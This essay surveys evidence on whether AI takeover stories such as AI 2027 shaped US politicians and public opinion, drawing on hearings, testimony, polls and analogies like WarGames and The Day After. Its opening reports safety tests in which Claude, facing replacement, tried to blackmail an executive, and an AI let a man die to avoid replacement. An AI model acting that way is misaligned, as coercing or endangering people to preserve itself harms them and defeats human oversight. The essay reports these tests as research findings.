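The members seemed more alarmed by experiments than by fiction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in which the company's model Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. Claude learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it, and in some runs it tried to blackmail him. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked Clark whether he should worry about his own computer turning on him, and wasn't much comforted by the answer. Krishnamoorthi brought up another test, in which an AI called Alex let a man called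 Kyle die to avoid being replaced.

These tests are a bit like very short takeover stories, with invented characters and a motive for the AI. But a real AI system chose the ending, so legislators probably find them more persuasive than stories written by novelists or forecasters.

Some ideas in the hearing do resemble those in the stories. Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, asked about AI that could do its own research. Mark Beall, a witness who had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, replied that "the danger starts" when an AI can build its own successors. In *AI 2027*, the danger similarly comes from AIs that build their own successors.

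But Beall also told the committee that AI systems are "grown" rather than built. MIRI later credited *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with bringing that idea into public discussion, although Beall spoke almost three months before the book went on sale. People who worked on AI risk were already using this language, so hearing a story's idea in Congress doesn't show that it came from the story.

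Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found the members' questions far better informed than they would have been a few months earlier, though it said this optimism might be wishful thinking. At the time, Congress was still considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

Any members who had read *AI 2027* may have kept quiet about it because OpenBrain and Agent-2 would have needed explaining, whereas everyone in the room had heard of *The Matrix*. That is a simpler explanation than a fear of sounding like science fiction, which evidently didn't bother Krishnamoorthi.

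### Authors as witnesses

Kokotajlo himself testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate their own research, and put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He compared the humans in a company that had automated its research to a board of directors, who would depend on AI systems to explain what was happening.

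This is close to the plot of *AI 2027*, but he didn't name the scenario in his five-minute talk to the senators, even though he is the best-known author of a takeover story. He introduced himself as a former forecaster at OpenAI who now runs a small research nonprofit. His main example was a real attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He also complained that OpenAI had given outside investigators only six days on its premises. He compared this to asking someone to look into a death at Jurassic Park without letting them ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

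The invitation shows that some senators thought Kokotajlo worth hearing. *AI 2027* probably helped, since it had made him much better known, but the subcommittee might have invited him anyway because he had worked at a leading AI company and resigned over safety.

Kokotajlo's recommendations would be easier to trace than his story. He called for AI companies to be more open and to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to, for example, 10%. If a bill included that figure and its sponsor credited him, that would be good evidence of his influence, though not necessarily of the scenario's.

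Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* opens with the story of the Omega Team, was also on a list of advisers that month. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders had arranged for senators of both parties to meet on 16 September with Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Tegmark is a physicist who has campaigned on AI risk for more than a decade, so his fiction is unlikely to have been the main reason for his inclusion. A private briefing leaves no transcript and may have more influence than a public hearing, where members often perform for the cameras.

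### Britain and the European Union

Governments outside America were discussing loss of control over AI before *AI 2027* or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, warned the United Nations, mostly as a joke, about "pink-eyed terminators" from the future. Rishi Sunak gave a serious warning in October 2023 that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He hosted an international summit on AI safety the following week.

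The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also mentions the risk that humans lose control of AI that doesn't behave as they intended. Neither story can have prompted this mention. The stories could still affect how strictly officials apply the law, but that would be hard to see from outside.

European policymakers now have scenarios of their own, such as the five by the think tank CFG. British ministers have to publish lists of their official meetings, but not of what they read. The meeting records are useful for tracing lobbyists. In June 2025 Transformer reported that new documents showed the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

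### Other reasons to worry, and reasons not to

By September 2026 American politicians had more immediate reasons to worry about AI than a story from the year before. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) attributed the alarm to people at Anthropic who had warned that week that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) covered critics who thought Congress had ignored such warnings for too long.

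The warnings had much the same message as the takeover stories, but they came from people helping to build the technology. They were also news, whereas *AI 2027* had been out since April 2025. The stories may have prepared some politicians to take the warnings seriously, but politicians who had never heard of *AI 2027* could have reacted the same way. The reports from that week don't show whether the stories had any influence.

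Many Republicans weren't alarmed. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found that some in Congress dismissed the warnings as a money grab by the largest AI companies, which they deeply distrusted. Trump called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. He softened a little in October, when he announced a task force on superintelligence, but in November he told foreign leaders that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation".

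David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had been hostile for longer. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He described these as predictions that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become godlike. He argued that the leading models were instead bunched together. Two months later he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it.

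A count of readers in government should include hostile ones, and Sacks may be one of them. The prediction he rejected is very close to the plot of *AI 2027*. If he had the scenario in mind, it reached one of the most important people in American AI policy.

### The survey of officials

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported on a survey released on 2 September 2026. Dozens of the officials surveyed thought there was at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI. Nearly half of all respondents worked or had worked at the Defense Department.

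The survey is evidence that the concern exists inside government, including among people whose careers had nothing to do with LessWrong. It came out the week before Anthropic's warnings, so those warnings can't explain the answers.

However, "dozens" can't be converted to a share without knowing how many people answered. Forty worried officials would be four-fifths of 50 respondents but only a tenth of 400. Officials who worry about AI are also more likely to fill in a survey about it. The 10% threshold groups people who think disaster is unlikely with people who expect it.

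The result is even weaker evidence about takeover stories. An official could have reached 10% after reading *AI 2027*, seeing a classified report, using AI at work or watching *The Terminator*. The Defense Department was also in a fierce argument about the military use of AI, which gave its staff a reason to think about the subject. To begin to separate these influences, a survey would also need to cover what officials had read.

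### What a documented effect looks like

Fred Kaplan's 2016 book *Dark Territory* describes how the film *WarGames* led an American president to change policy on computers. In the film, which opened in June 1983, a teenager breaks into a military computer by telephone, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war.

Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June. The following Wednesday, he was discussing nuclear missiles with his advisers and a group of congressmen when he put down his notes and started describing the plot. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. After fifteen months of memos and meetings, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

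This evidence is much stronger than any for *AI 2027* or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It includes the date of the viewing, a question asked in front of witnesses, the answer and a signed order. For Vance and *AI 2027*, the record shows only that he read it.

*WarGames* had two advantages, though. One of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, was a family friend of the Reagans, and the writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been warning about insecure computers since 1967. The film prompted the president to ask his question, and Vessey could get the answer in a week because experts already knew it.

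Reagan also responded to only part of the story. In the film, the military's computer keeps trying to launch the missiles by itself after the boy has stopped playing, so the plot loosely resembles an AI takeover story. But the directive dealt with break-ins. It gave the National Security Agency so much power over civilian computers that Congress cut back the agency's role in 1987.

At Camp David in 2023, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. That October, he signed a long executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who had watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". But Biden was already worried about AI, and the White House had been negotiating safety promises with AI companies before the film came out, so he would probably have signed some kind of order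 without it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Reagan's question was unusually easy to act on. A general could find out within days whether an outsider could break into a military computer, and the government could then start fixing its own machines. If a president read *AI 2027* and asked the same question, experts would disagree about the answer, and private companies would own the AI systems.

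## Whether the stories change public opinion

Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether takeover stories change people's minds, and no public poll seems to have asked whether people have heard of *AI 2027* or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The evidence has to come from similar cases, the best of which is more than forty years old.

### An hour with one of the authors

The survey of Soares's audience at Harvard comes closest to testing whether the stories change public opinion. Soares presented the book's argument for 13 minutes, then took questions, some of them objections, from Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average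 estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%. That sounds more dramatic, but people were choosing from seven ranges, and the median only moved up by one range. Most of the audience, 61%, gave the same answer both times. The people who moved most were those who had heard least about the subject:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
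|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If takeover stories work the same way, an outsider is a much more valuable reader than an insider. But the top row describes 15 people who chose to spend an evening on the subject, with no control group and no later follow-up. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may also want to be polite, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed.

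### Articles, arguments and headlines

A written warning can change some answers within a single session. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how Americans see it, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change people's views, they also gave 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Three failed a comprehension test, leaving 97.

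Those 97 ended up with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000 for the first and 37 for the second. Bayes factors don't measure the size of the changes. The safety-testing questions differed before and after, which may explain some of the drop in confidence.

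The experiment was inconclusive about whether readers changed their beliefs about losing control of AI, which are the beliefs a takeover story is most likely to affect. It had only 97 readers, so it could easily have missed a modest change.

Hou and colleagues paid each person $16.50. At that rate, showing Floyd's video to 500 people and something else to another 500 would cost $16,500 plus the recruitment site's fees. That is about a tenth of what the video cost to make.

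Plain arguments seem to have less effect. The research group AI Impacts showed about 570 people arguments about AI risk. Those who saw no counterarguments raised their estimate of the danger by an average of 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When people also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate than raised it. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button.

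Advocates sometimes report much bigger effects. In the pilot for *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of people reported more concern about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. The two figures don't really conflict, since many people can each become slightly more worried. But people who have just read a warning can probably guess which answer the researcher wants.

The Existential Risk Observatory's tests have a related problem. *AI X-risk in the News* reports increased awareness in 48% of people who saw an article by Yudkowsky in Time. The figures ranged from around 30% for Fox News to 52% for The Economist. The Observatory measures awareness by asking people which events could cause human extinction and checking whether they name AI. Someone who has just read Yudkowsky's article can name AI whether or not they believe it could cause extinction.

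The largest experiments tested a common complaint that stories like *AI 2027* distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about its benefits or about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. People were already much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, and the catastrophe headlines increased their worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms.

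Hoes was not an advocate for the AI safety community. Her summary, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, called the catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom", so it is less likely that she was looking for a result that suited people who warn about them. But a headline takes a few seconds to read, and *AI 2027* takes well over an hour. A full story could have a larger effect, or it could take up enough of a reader's attention to cause the distraction that headlines didn't.

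*AI 2027* is also about timing, and warnings about timing seem to have unusually little effect. Menon and Zhang told some Americans that major AI breakthroughs were imminent and gave others more distant dates. Those told that breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Across all the groups, concern about unemployment rose modestly, but policy preferences hardly changed. The experiment was about jobs, so the result may not apply to warnings about extinction. Still, it is some evidence against Alexander's hope that making a short timeline feel plausible would change how people think.

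### What a story might add

Kokotajlo, Gwern and the others chose stories partly because they expected a vivid sequence of events to affect readers more than an argument would. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study led by Tabi Ward, offers some support for this. In the study, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a biased facial recognition system. ChatGPT had drafted the stories, and each came in two versions, one about a single victim and one about the scale of the problem. Both versions increased concern, but the single-victim version increased it more, apparently because readers found it more vivid.

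The gap between the two versions was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.06 points on the study's scale. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future rather than based on a news report, which is mildly encouraging for writers of takeover stories. *AI 2027*, by contrast, describes the deaths of almost everyone in a few sentences and doesn't name any of the victims.

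A story might work even better if the reader were in it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write about their own lives in a future where some distant risk has become real. The researchers tested it with scenarios about cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites, and compared it with a ready-made story and with unrelated writing. They reported the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.5 would move an average person above about 69% of the comparison group.

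| Effect of the personalised story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close it felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views, compared with a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel much closer, but only the satellite story greatly changed what people wanted the government to do, perhaps because most people had never thought about satellite security and had no existing opinion on it. A reader can find a story frighteningly real and still not change their mind about policy. This could easily happen to readers of *AI 2027*, because it recommends no policy.

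One small experiment did use an AI scenario. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* recruited 42 people from a LessWrong channel on Telegram and asked them how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways. About half first had to respond to an imaginary crisis, and they gave somewhat higher estimates than the rest. Of those who faced the crisis, 38% authorised a military strike. With about 21 people per group, all from an insiders' channel, the experiment doesn't show how the public would react.

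*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by a group of communications and policy organisations, reports testing messages on 1,063 people. It argues that lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems raise concern more effectively than extinction does, partly because people can picture these things happening to them. Another reason it gives is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. *AI 2027* may help readers overcome this bias because it takes them through the acceleration month by month.

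Hoes and Gilardi also found that people worry more about present harms, but a storyteller can't infer from this which subject would raise readers' concern more. Someone already anxious about deepfakes may have less room to become more anxious than someone who has never considered an AI takeover.

### Fear of AI before and after the stories

Polls on AI and extinction predate the 2025 stories. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov surveyed 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024, four months before *AI 2027*, the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

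The 2023 poll came within weeks of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and of Yudkowsky's article in Time, when the news was full of warnings. The fall since then shows that fear of AI can change by about ten points without a famous takeover story. It also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. If a poll in late 2025 had found 46% again, the rise from 2024 would have suggested that *AI 2027* had a large effect, even though the figure was the same as in 2023.

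Several surveys took place in October 2025, about a month after the book came out. Yahoo and YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults between 23 and 27 October. Android Central covered the result under the title *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, though the article itself added a "maybe". The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that Max Tegmark co-founded, reported that nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until companies could prove it was safe.

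Neither survey repeated YouGov's earlier question, so neither can show a rise. The institute also asked where people got their information about AI, and the top sources included social media, traditional news and science communicators. All of these carried retellings of *AI 2027*, but they also carried other stories about AI, so the answers can't isolate its effect on opinion.

Otto's surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory are more useful because they repeated the same question four times. In each survey, Americans listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in a survey Otto reported by the end of 2025. The last survey had about 300 respondents, so its figure could be off by five points either way, and Otto calls the method rough because some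 people don't take the questions seriously. But the rise from 15% to 24% is probably too large to be chance.

The surveys don't show that a story caused the rise. The last two were up to twenty months apart, and *AI 2027* appeared about halfway between them. The fastest rise was the first, five points in the four months after ChatGPT's launch, before *AI 2027* or the book existed.

Other AI news arrived almost every month. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and the company published the test in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July, the day before Floyd's video appeared. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, and the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with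 ChatGPT. The book went on sale on 16 September. People polled in October had lived through all of this, and far more of them had used a chatbot than had read the book.

These events also make the stories more believable, so the causes are hard to separate even in principle. If a person dismissed *AI 2027* in April, remembered it when Grok misbehaved in July, and told a pollster in October that they were worried, both the story and the incident would be partly responsible.

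People who worry about AI aren't necessarily thinking of takeover, either. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports on 403 people who rated 16 concerns in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came out well ahead. Political views made no significant difference to how worried people were overall. In a discussion of a voter poll by The Argument, a participant said that "the formation of public opinion on AI is literally happening in real time". If so, a story could influence people more now than after their views have settled, but so could everything else they hear.

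### The forecast that 4% will name AI

*AI 2027* predicts that only 4% of Americans will name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the country's most important problem, even though AI systems in the scenario have become expert hackers. The host of AI Explained thought this underestimated how angry people would be. Kokotajlo and his co-authors stood by the figure, partly because they expected companies to keep their most frightening systems secret, and partly because the poll is so hard to move that climate change had got only 1% the month before.

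Climate change scores so low because Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offers no list of answers. People who name AI likewise have to think of it themselves and choose it over inflation, immigration and the government.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in August and September 2026, up from less than half a percent from May to July. Gallup typically interviews about a thousand people, so 1% is around ten people. To reach the forecast, the share would have to quadruple, and every answer in the category would have to be about AI.

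The increase in August came sixteen months after *AI 2027* and almost eleven months after the book, so neither is likely to explain it. The increase is also so small that a few respondents answering differently could have produced it.

Other forecasters expect a higher figure than *AI 2027* does. An early estimate on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) put the combined share for January 2028 at 19.3%. The estimate later fell to 11.7%, still almost three times the figure in *AI 2027*. One reason given there for a lower number was that technology had stayed below half a percent despite the previous three years of AI news. McGuire went further in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicting that AI policy would be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, even though it wasn't on Gallup's list when he wrote.

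The Gallup figure and the Future of Life Institute's survey together suggest that most Americans will support a pause when asked about it, but hardly any name AI unprompted as the country's main problem. A takeover story that only persuaded more people to agree with a pause would leave the harder task undone, which is getting people to care about AI more than about prices.

### *The Day After*

Researchers have measured the effects of one widely seen catastrophe story. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, during and after a nuclear war. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, or 62% of the homes watching television at the time. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million. Even the lower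 figure is more than a third of the country in one evening, while the *AI 2027* website took most of a year to reach 5 million users worldwide.

Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons got advance copies, held viewing parties and wrote a manual to help supporters talk to the press. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and the preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime. A group of anti-nuclear doctors cleared their schedules for the next day to look after distraught viewers, but the hotlines for those viewers stayed mostly quiet.

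Crossen and colleagues surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film aired. The film did not transform people's views on weapons or nuclear war. The researchers also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The film helped President Reagan, although its critics had expected it to undermine his policies.

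There may not have been many people left to convert. Overpeck notes that by 1982, up to eight in ten Americans already supported a nuclear freeze in polls. In a late 1981 poll that Overpeck also cites, three-quarters expected a nuclear war within a few years. Support for slowing AI down is slightly lower, but still high enough to limit how many people a takeover story could convert.

People also interpreted the film to fit what they already believed. A television news programme followed two families. One supported the freeze and thought the film would wake up complacent people, while the other opposed the freeze and called the film propaganda. Neither family could name a scene that supported or contradicted its position.

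Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked less about government policy and more about how people felt and what they planned to do, and got a very different result. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents thought more about nuclear war, were less hopeful about surviving one, were less keen to survive, and were less confident that they could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

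This partly contradicts a prediction in a smaller study by Steyaert (1985), who tested 63 students before and after the film. Steyaert expected viewers to become less willing to act, because the film frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the danger. However, Crossen and colleagues found no surge of activity to match viewers' intentions. Much like the film, *AI 2027* frightens its audience without offering a clear way to remove the danger, whereas *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends with chapters on how to respond.

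Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. The controversy had filled newspapers and news programmes for weeks, so these people had heard about the film anyway. Similarly, a study that compares readers of *AI 2027* with non-readers will underestimate its effect if the non-readers have heard about the story through the BBC or Glenn Beck.

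Another frightening ABC drama drew a large audience and set off a national argument, but opinion on defence again changed by no more than a few points. William Adams, one of the researchers on the 1986 study, polled people before and after *Amerika*, a 1987 series about life under Soviet occupation. The share who thought military spending was too high was 45% before the series and 42% among viewers afterwards, according to EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank.

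Reagan saw the film early, on a tape at Camp David on 10 October, four months after he had watched *WarGames* there. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day calls the film "very effective" and records that it "left me greatly depressed". Three sentences later, he wrote that his own reaction was that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy, so the entry doesn't prove that the film changed him, although people often quote the words "greatly depressed" as proof that it did.

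By 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planning to "take it over" by saying that it showed why his government should carry on as before. Secretary of State George Shultz made roughly that argument on ABC straight after the film. This could help explain the rise in support for Reagan that Crossen and colleagues found, although they called people the same evening and many may not have seen Shultz.

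Historians disagree about how much the film influenced Reagan. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. Overpeck finds no immediate effect, since Reagan still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe. A historian interviewed for the Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* agrees that Reagan became more conciliatory from that autumn, but thinks people exaggerate the film's role because Reagan had been an actor.

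Craig's claim is easier to defend because it includes other events. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in early November they nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a real attack. In the diary entry where Reagan dismissed the film as propaganda, he also described a briefing that day on the American plan for nuclear war, which he found "most sobering". Earlier in the entry, he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to tell them America did not intend to attack.
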